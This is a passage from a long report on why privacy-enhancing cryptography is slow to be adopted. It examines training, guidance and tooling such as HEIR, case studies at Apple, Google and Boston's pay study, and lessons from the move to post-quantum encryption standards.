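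*Lessons Learned* (Munilla Garrido, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 24 people at nine companies that had not deployed differential privacy. Five of them, all at one company, were data stewards, who decide which analysts may see sensitive data. The stewards suggested more privacy training for the analysts, but the study did not test the effects of training. None of the stewards had the technical training to run an analyst's program, which would have let the analyst get results without seeing the data.

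Training the stewards would not have been enough, because the company's systems didn't support this way of working either. Analysts also said they had to look at raw records to find errors in the data. Munilla Garrido and colleagues conclude that putting differential privacy into practice is "primarily an engineering problem". Their evidence partly supports training, but it more strongly supports improving data and software.

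Most workplace training doesn't teach developers how to use privacy-enhancing cryptography. In *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022), 23 of 30 software practitioners reported no training specifically in privacy. The courses that companies did offer mainly covered internal policies and regulations such as the GDPR. These may help managers recognise legal problems, but they won't teach developers technical skills such as where to store an FHE key.

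*SoK*, a 2025 review of how developers build privacy into software, recommends teaching them the practical work their role requires instead of general awareness. The evidence it reviews is limited. For example, researchers had tried one teaching method, a set of cards that prompt ideas about privacy, only on software students. *Privacy Engineering* (2026), a broader review, concludes that training and workplace culture strongly influence whether privacy processes stay in use, but this conclusion rests on two studies of privacy work in general.

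Courses on the basics are available. SPECTRO, an EU-funded consortium of 12 higher education institutions and several other partners, offers a part-time course on PETs. One lecture covers secret sharing and MPC, and another explains how to outsource a computation with homomorphic encryption. These lectures teach a developer enough to understand what a supplier is offering, but probably not enough to build a safe service.

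NIST's 2026 workshop on privacy-enhancing cryptography is a three-day online event for people with different perspectives, which the agency describes as a "learning environment". Neither NIST's announcement nor SPECTRO's course description reports how many people attended or what they went on to build. The IAPP, the association for privacy professionals, offers certificates in privacy law, management and technology. These can show an employer that someone knows the concepts, but the Diffprivlib results suggest that this knowledge doesn't guarantee practical skill.

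### What written guidance leaves out

A good best-practice document would help readers choose a tool and then set it up safely. The UN handbook, written for statisticians, data scientists and IT specialists, works well for choosing a tool. It groups the organisations in a project by whether they supply data, compute on it or receive results. For each technology, it describes past uses, costs and the kinds of attacker the technology can withstand. A hospital's IT department could use it to draw up a shortlist.

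The handbook also advises data owners to apply the protection themselves, on their own premises, before they release anything. This rule would prevent many mistakes. For example, a bank that followed it would not let its secret key reach the company's server. But the handbook deliberately avoids cryptographic detail, so a developer could not configure an FHE program from it.

Guidance from regulators has a similar gap. According to Klymenko and colleagues, the ICO's guidance discusses differential privacy, ZKPs and MPC in detail and explains how these techniques can help with compliance. But the researchers consider it, like other recent reports, a broad overview that doesn't meet the needs of particular roles. Three of them, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes, have since written a guide for non-technical readers, *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

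Some newer guides are written for a single profession. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) has published separate guides for education researchers and for companies that sell software to schools (*FPF Releases Practitioner Guides on Privacy Enhancing Technologies for Education Stakeholders*). In the researchers' guide, FPF covers the trade-offs to understand before choosing a technology and tells readers to report the ε they used for differential privacy. That instruction is more useful than general advice because another researcher can check whether an author followed it.

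The HomomorphicEncryption.org tables give developers exact limits for FHE parameters but don't help anyone decide whether to use FHE. There is also room for guidance on where to keep keys, when to release exact results and how to test a program on encrypted data. This is the strongest argument that adoption needs best practices, since a standard for an algorithm doesn't cover these decisions and most hospitals have nobody who could work them out alone.

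### What compilers still ask of developers

If software could make these decisions, much of the training would be unnecessary. HEIR already automates much of the work of turning a trained model into an encrypted program. Its developers eventually want to offer products with a few simple settings, like those of ordinary compilers, but Kun acknowledges that they still have far to go.

A developer must first convert the model into a format that HEIR can read. Popular machine learning frameworks have tools for this, but HEIR doesn't yet support every operation in PyTorch, one of the most widely used. The developer must then mark by hand which inputs are secret and state the range of values that can enter each activation function, the non-linear step between layers.

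The ranges matter because the polynomials that replace these functions are accurate only over a limited interval. The sigmoid function, for example, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A simple substitute is 0.5 + 0.15*x* − 0.0016*x*³, which stays within about 0.12 of the true value for *x* between −8 and 8. At *x* = 20 the sigmoid is almost exactly 1, but the polynomial gives 0.5 + 3 − 12.8 = −9.3.

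If this happened in a middle layer of a fraud detector, the server would continue computing with the wrong number, because it can't read any of the values. Stating a wider range would be safer, but the program would need a more complex polynomial and run more slowly. Kun is working on a feature that would estimate the ranges from sample data. That should help with typical transactions, but a fraudulent one may be unusual enough to fall outside the estimated ranges, so someone who knows the data would still need to check them.

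Settings such as the number of bits for each multiplication also affect precision and speed. HEIR lets developers adjust them, but Kun says finding the right balance "requires HE expertise". Developers who use the compiler therefore need to know less cryptography, but they still need some.

*ComputeFHE* (2026) describes a library meant to make FHE even simpler to use. Developers write ordinary-looking C++ code, and the library encrypts a value when they store it and decrypts it when they convert it back. The paper says that beginners can start using the library without deep expertise in homomorphic encryption, but it supports this with a description of the design and reports no tests with beginners.

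Automatic decryption could even make the key-handling mistake more likely, because a program that can decrypt must have access to the secret key. If a beginner runs the whole program on a rented server, the code will work, but the server's operator may be able to read everything. A good tool would require developers to specify which part runs on the user's machine and which on the server, even though this adds a step. OpenDP users also had to do more work, and they got the right answer.

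### Managed services and AI assistants

A managed service could spare most organisations the programming. The supplier would choose the parameters, convert the model and maintain the servers, and a hospital, for example, would install an application that encrypts its scans. The hospital's own developers would then need little training. The hospital would still have to make sure that the supplier never gets the key, even if the supplier offers to store it for convenience, because a supplier with the key could decrypt the scans.

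A supplier also can't make the technology work for a project it doesn't suit. Kun has talked to many people who wanted to use homomorphic encryption and only later realised that their server needed to learn something about the user's data. In such cases, a short briefing for managers at the start would probably save more money than a better compiler.

AI coding assistants may make a bigger difference, because they can give explanations as well as write code. In *DPCheatSheet*, Chu, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied how three experts and six novices used language models to write differential privacy programs. The experts succeeded within a few prompts, but the novices had trouble stating what they needed and could not verify the code they got.

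This was a small study of differential privacy, and the assistants have improved a lot since. A current assistant might ask the novice about the missing requirements. For example, it could ask the developers of the bank's credit service where the secret key will be kept, and refuse to put it on the company's server. But it would depend on their answers, and they may not know that the company's debugging code keeps a copy of the key.

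People who use AI assistants may also need help checking the answers. *DPrivBench* (2026), which tests how well language models reason about differential privacy, includes false claims about algorithms that look standard but have one changed detail that breaks the protection. A novice who can't recognise such an error has to trust the assistant's answer or pay somebody to check it.

AI may help most with lack of awareness, which the Canadian researchers considered a key barrier. The differential privacy specialist who blogs as Ted spent years trying to make the technology easier to use with better software, documentation and outreach. Now non-experts ask a language model how to share sensitive data safely, and it recommends differential privacy and offers to build it into their software. Ted expected the results to be terrible and has since taken on contracts to review them. If other organisations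 work this way, they may need a specialist only for a few days of checking, which a hospital or small bank could afford more easily than a permanent team.

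## What systems in use show about the need for standards

A few organisations already use encrypted computation in their routine work. Four questions help explain how they managed it: whether a formal standard for the method existed at launch, whether the organisation had its own cryptographers, whether it controlled the software at both ends, and whether any buyer demanded a certificate. Apple's encrypted lookups are the largest case, and Google's statistics on Android phones and a study of pay in Boston are useful comparisons.

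### Apple's encrypted lookups

Apple has used homomorphic encryption in its phones since 2024. *Apple’s Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (Rishi and Mughees, 2025), a conference talk by two Apple employees, describes "several features running on over a billion devices".

The simpler features look up an exact match. When a call comes from an unknown number, the phone encrypts the number and sends it to a server, which returns the caller's name, also encrypted. The same method fetches a company's logo for an email and checks whether a web address is on a list of adult sites.

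Suppose the server's list contains 7, 4 and 9, and the phone wants the second value. In the most basic form of this technique, the phone sends encryptions of 0, 1 and 0. The server computes 7 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 4 under encryption and can't tell which value it has returned. It has to process the whole list every time.

Enhanced Visual Search, which lets people search their photos for landmarks, needs an approximate match instead. Apple describes roughly these steps:

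1. A model on the phone finds the part of a photo that may show a landmark and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures.
2. The phone works out which section of Apple's landmark database is closest to the embedding.
3. The phone encrypts the embedding and sends it, along with the number of the section, through a relay that another company operates. The relay hides the phone's network address from Apple.
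4. The server compares the encrypted embedding with every landmark in that section and returns the encrypted similarity scores.
5. The phone decrypts the scores, and a second model on the phone picks the best match.

The comparison in step 4 is a sum of products. If the photo's embedding is (3, 1), a landmark with the embedding (4, 1) scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13, and one with (2, 5) scores 11, so the first is the better match. All the neural networks run unencrypted on the phone. The encrypted part has no activation functions and needs no bootstrapping, so it is much easier than running a whole model under encryption.

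Apple's system breaks two of Kun's four rules of thumb for private inference, because it has an enormous number of users and its database of famous landmarks has no obvious need for secrecy. Apple keeps the database on a server because it is too big for a phone. Rishi and Mughees put an index of 500 million entries at 120 gigabytes, but wanted the feature to take up only a few megabytes of storage.

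Small evaluation keys make it manageable to serve many users. Google's biggest HEIR examples need about 40 GiB of these keys per user, but in Apple's benchmark the total traffic per query was only 0.56 megabytes. The evaluation key makes up most of each request. Rishi and Mughees link sending the key with each request to anonymity, presumably because a key stored on the server would let Apple connect one request with the next.

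In the same benchmark, Apple's method handled more than 25,000 queries a second. An earlier system called Tiptoe handled 909 and needed about 31 times as much traffic. These figures assume 10,000 processor cores and a public dataset of 3.2 million entries, so they don't measure Apple's live service. For Apple's method, they work out to about 0.4 seconds of one core's time per query.

Dividing the database into sections saves a lot of work but leaks information about the photo, because the server has to know which section to search, and a section might contain mostly churches or mostly mountains. The phone therefore sends fake queries along with the real ones, at random times, and the relay prevents Apple from linking them to one person. The designers measure the remaining leak with differential privacy and set ε to 0.8, which means that any pattern of queries the server sees is at most about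 2.2 times as likely with a given user's photos as without them, apart from a small allowance called δ.

Apple's article gives δ as one in a million, but the talk gives one in a billion. Loosely, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails for one user, so among a billion users it would fail for about 1,000 people with the first value and one with the second. Both values may be safe enough, but an outsider can't tell which one the phones use. An independent certificate could show which, so outside checks would be useful even for a company with Apple's expertise.

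### Where Apple used standards and where it wrote its own

No formal FHE standard existed when Apple launched these features. HomomorphicEncryption.org's parameter tables were available, but Apple doesn't say how it chose its settings, only that they give 128-bit security against both ordinary and quantum computers. Apple mentions no certificate for the encryption in its account.

The relay does follow a formal standard, the IETF's Oblivious HTTP. Apple controls the encryption at both ends, so it could choose any scheme. But the relay belongs to another company, so the two companies had to agree on how to exchange messages.

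Caller lookup is a mixed case, because outside developers can run the servers. Apple gives them a free library, so they don't have to invent a scheme or a message format. According to *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, the post that introduced the library, the lookup feature requires parameters with 128-bit post-quantum security. Apple's specification serves much of the purpose of a standard, although no standards committee approved it. The developers needed common rules, and Apple could set them because it controlled access to the phones.

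### Google's statistics from Android phones

Google uses secure aggregation to measure how often the safety features on Android phones raise correct warnings, without seeing the private content that triggered them. Secure aggregation is a type of MPC in which a server learns the sum of many users' numbers but none of the individual numbers.

Suppose three phones have recorded 4, 7 and 2 correct warnings. Each phone adds a random secret number to its count and keeps the last three digits of the result.

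| | Phone 1 | Phone 2 | Phone 3 | Total, modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 4 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Secret number | 310 | 545 | 820 | 675 |
| Number sent to the server | 314 | 552 | 822 | 688 |

The server adds the bottom row and gets 688. If it receives only the total of the secret numbers, 675, it can subtract that to get 13, which doesn't reveal what any one phone recorded.

Giving the server that total without the separate secrets is the difficult part. Google had already deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but their use was limited because phones had to stay online for several rounds of messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) presents a version in which each phone sends its data in a single message. This version replaces the simple addition in the example with lattice-based encryption, the family that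 FHE also belongs to. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to unlock the total, and noise is added for differential privacy.

Google runs the whole process inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). If someone finds a flaw in the hardware, the encryption still protects each phone's data. The TEE also lets outsiders check that the server is running the published code.

Gascón and Raykova don't say how many phones take part. They write that SafetyCore, a service available on Android 9 and later, "will leverage" the new system, so at least part of the deployment was still to come in May 2026. The earlier generations are better evidence of routine use.

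The blog post mentions no formal standard or certificate for the protocol. Google controls both the server and the service on the phone, so it can change protocols without negotiating a format with competitors. It also has many specialists. Gascón and Raykova, both research scientists at Google, thank 28 other contributors by name. A hospital's staff could take a course in secure aggregation and still be far from able to build such a system.

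### Boston's pay study

The Boston Women's Workforce Council measures gender and racial pay gaps among Boston-area employers every two years. Employers were reluctant to hand over payroll data, and MPC meant they did not have to find a third party they would all trust, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Secure MPC Webinar Notes* (2019). Lapets, Jansen and colleagues also wanted to help organisations that lacked technical skills and infrastructure, so they built a web application at Boston University that employers could use without installing special software (*Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*).

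Each employer enters its payroll figures, and the software splits them into pieces and masks them with random numbers, as Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) explains. The university provides the computing service, and the council sees only combined results. The arithmetic is simple, since the average pay of women in a job category, for example, requires only their total wages and the number of women. The study is statistical and doesn't involve an AI model.

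The table combines figures from the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* and Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026).

| Round | Organisations | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,000 |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 |
| 2025 | 101 | 125,000 |

The 2025 round covered about 11% of employees in the metropolitan area. About a quarter fewer organisations took part than in 2021. The sources don't explain the drop, and it may have nothing to do with the cryptography. Even so, the system is well past the pilot stage, since employers have used it for nearly a decade.

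The first round took place years before ISO/IEC published its MPC standards in 2023 and 2024. Employers seem to have relied on the people involved rather than on standards. Kim Borman, the council's director, told Boston University, "Employers, large and small, trust us." Borman has an interest in saying so, but more than 100 organisations volunteered their data in 2025.

That trust may matter because MPC can fail if the parties collude, and the council is now housed at Boston University, which also provides the computing service. Employers can't rely on the council and the university having separate interests, as they might with unrelated companies, though this doesn't mean that the two collude.

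### What the four questions reveal

The Estonian study of students and taxes belongs in the same comparison, although it was a single project.

| System | Formal standard for the method at launch | Cryptographers | Control of both ends | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple image search | No | Apple's own | Apple, except the relay | None mentioned |
| Apple caller lookup | No | Apple's own | Apple sets the rules for outside servers | None mentioned |
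| Google's 2026 aggregation | None mentioned | Google's own | Google | None mentioned |
| Boston pay study | No | Boston University | The university's software | None mentioned |
| Estonian study | No | Cybernetica | Cybernetica's software on three organisations' servers | No, but a state IT centre reviewed the code |

Apple's features show that a company can put this cryptography into production without a formal standard. But they don't show whether ordinary buyers of the technology need one, because Apple had its own experts to choose the parameters and didn't have to persuade a purchasing department that they were safe. Probably very few iPhone customers ask which encryption scheme the phone uses to recognise landmarks.

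None of the five systems was a cryptographic product that an independent customer had to compare with rivals, pay for and renew, so their lack of certificates is weak evidence about what hospitals and banks want. If a supplier had tried to sell Apple's image search to a hospital, the hospital might well have asked for the assurance Apple was able to give itself.

Boston's employers were the most like ordinary buyers, because they didn't need to understand MPC. They relied on a trusted university and a simple web form instead of a standard and a training course. Hospitals might accept a similar arrangement for joint statistics. But filling in a form every two years is much easier than connecting an encrypted model to a hospital's daily work, and Boston's employers could withdraw without disrupting anything important.

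The table also leaves out failures. Suppose 200 organisations had tried to build encrypted services without a standard and only five had succeeded. Those five would give conference talks and publish articles, while most of the other 195 would drop the idea without publishing anything. A table of the successes would look the same if only five had tried and all of them had succeeded. There are also no cases with a formal standard for comparison, so the table can't show whether a standard would have produced more successes or made these services safer.

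### Why language model services chose TEEs

Large technology companies have also launched private services for language models, but these protect the data with hardware. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone. Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute (Yagnik, 2025), runs Gemini models in the cloud. Google uses it to improve suggestions on its Pixel 10 phones and to summarise recordings in more languages.

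Speed is enough to explain this choice. If a model normally takes 10 seconds to write an answer, the TEE overheads of 11% to 38% that *EnclaveX* measured would increase that to between 11 and 14 seconds. FHE, at about 10,000 times the normal running time, would increase it to almost 28 hours. The companies would still have chosen TEEs if ISO/IEC had published its entire FHE standard before these services launched.

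In exchange, users have to trust the hardware and the software running on it. Gascón and Raykova write that researchers regularly find side-channel vulnerabilities in TEEs, which let an attacker work out secrets from clues such as how a program uses memory. They expect researchers to find more. For its phone statistics, Google responded by adding cryptography, which takes little computation when the server only has to add numbers. Google has no way to add FHE to Gemini with comparably little computation.

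Google designs the chips and runs the data centres for Private AI Compute, so its users have to trust one company in both roles. Customers of a service that uses Nvidia's hardware have some reassurance because the chip maker and the operator are different companies. Outside inspection can reduce the problem of relying on one company. Apple also uses its own chips, and it publishes the server software for researchers to examine.

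Standards mattered less here than speed, but they probably helped, because TEE services can use conventional encryption that laboratories already test. The protected environment itself varies more from company to company. Yagnik cites Google's own security framework and privacy principles but no outside standard for private inference. As with image search, Google could do without one because it makes the phone software and runs the server.

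Outside testing of AI models is a harder case, because the tester and the company have to agree on the code and the hardware. OpenMined supplied the specialists for its secure enclave pilot, so the pilot doesn't show that testers could arrange such a test alone. A public body that wanted to test models from ten companies would have to negotiate ten times, and a common specification would save it much of that work.

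### The move to post-quantum encryption

The strongest evidence for standards comes from post-quantum cryptography rather than privacy-enhancing cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that browsers and websites have long used to agree on a secret key. An attacker can also record traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. NIST therefore started an open competition for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, in August 2024.

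Uptake has been very fast where browser makers and large network companies could make the change. The main source of figures is Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. The table uses Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) and *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026), and takes the latest figure from GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

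| Group | Date | Share with post-quantum key agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to Cloudflare's network | early 2024 | 1.8% |
| | October 2025 | over 50% |
| | June 2026 | over two-thirds |
| | December 2026 | 73% |
| 100,000 leading web domains | September 2025 | 39% |
| Customers' own servers behind Cloudflare | 2023 | 0.5% |
| | October 2025 | 3.7% |

This change began before NIST published the final standard. Cloudflare turned on an earlier version of ML-KEM for nearly all its customers in October 2022, and Chrome made post-quantum key agreement the default on desktop computers in March 2024, five months before the standard was published. But NIST had already chosen the algorithm in 2022, so companies could deploy the draft with some confidence that the rest of the industry would adopt something very similar. The standards process helped adoption before the standard was finished.

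The main cause of delay in browsers was incompatible network equipment, again not a missing standard. Google began testing post-quantum methods in Chrome in 2016, but their larger keys could make a browser's first message too big for one packet. Some equipment couldn't handle this, so connections through it failed. Cloudflare believes that Chrome would have begun its wider rollout five years earlier without this problem. The companies solved it by testing and contacting the equipment's makers, which is closer to best practice than to a formal standard.

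Two internet protocols provide better evidence for the value of standards. The developers of TLS, which secures connections to websites, settled on one combination of ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, and an older method. IPsec, which secures many private company networks, had no common post-quantum standard, so vendors shipped their own incompatible versions. Cloudflare says this delayed the move to post-quantum cryptography by years. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026) likewise lists "broad adoption" of the combined method for the current version of TLS but only "some adoption" for IPsec. Other differences may have contributed. For example, browsers update themselves, while companies often leave network equipment unchanged for years.

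Encrypted AI would face the same problem as IPsec if a hospital wanted to use one supplier's encryption software with another supplier's model. Apple avoids this problem because it controls the phone and either controls the server or sets the rules for whoever runs it.

### What government deadlines add

On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum key agreement, and until the end of 2031 for digital signatures. It also directs officials to propose rules that would require many contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare already had post-quantum protection when he signed it, so the order can't explain that adoption. Earlier government targets, such as the US goal of 2035, may have encouraged companies, but they didn't require ordinary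 people to change browsers.

Deadlines are likely to matter more for the slower groups. One browser maker can protect millions of people with a software update, but someone has to upgrade each customer's server. Only 3.7% of those servers were ready in October 2025. Certificates, which prove a website's identity, are further behind. Those 73% of connections still use older certificates, and Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue a new kind by the end of March 2027.

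Cloudflare argues that the contractor rules may be the most important part of the order. Suppliers that change a product for the government will usually sell the same product to hospitals and banks, which then get the new encryption without having to understand it. The reasoning is sound, though Cloudflare sells such products and benefits from the demand. The order also directs NIST to speed up its validation of cryptographic modules, since a deadline is of little use if suppliers can't get their products certified in time.

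FHE can't simply be adopted the way ML-KEM has been, because most organisations have nothing for it to replace. ML-KEM replaces a method of agreeing on keys that nearly every website already uses, and it often needs less computing time than the older method. A government could order agencies to stop using an unsafe key-agreement method by a certain date. It would be much harder to order every hospital to encrypt its AI, because many models have no usable encrypted version.

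Recent research also shows how a standard can help after deployment. In November 2026 Anthropic announced quantum algorithms that attack some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations that use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because the attack is not practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reached a similar conclusion two weeks after some of the group's members first saw the results. It found that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare (2026) has since brought its deadline for completing that move forward to 2027, from 2029.

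The group could give all ML-KEM users the same answer because they share the same few parameter sets. FHE users have no such answer yet. The attack's advantage grows with the ring dimension *n*, which is 256 in ML-KEM and commonly 8,192 to 65,536 in FHE programs. This doesn't mean FHE is unsafe, since the attack would still need a large quantum computer and the group published no estimate of the computing resources it would need against FHE settings. Apple can ask its own cryptographers to work out an estimate for its phones, but a hospital would have to ask its supplier and have someone else check the reply.
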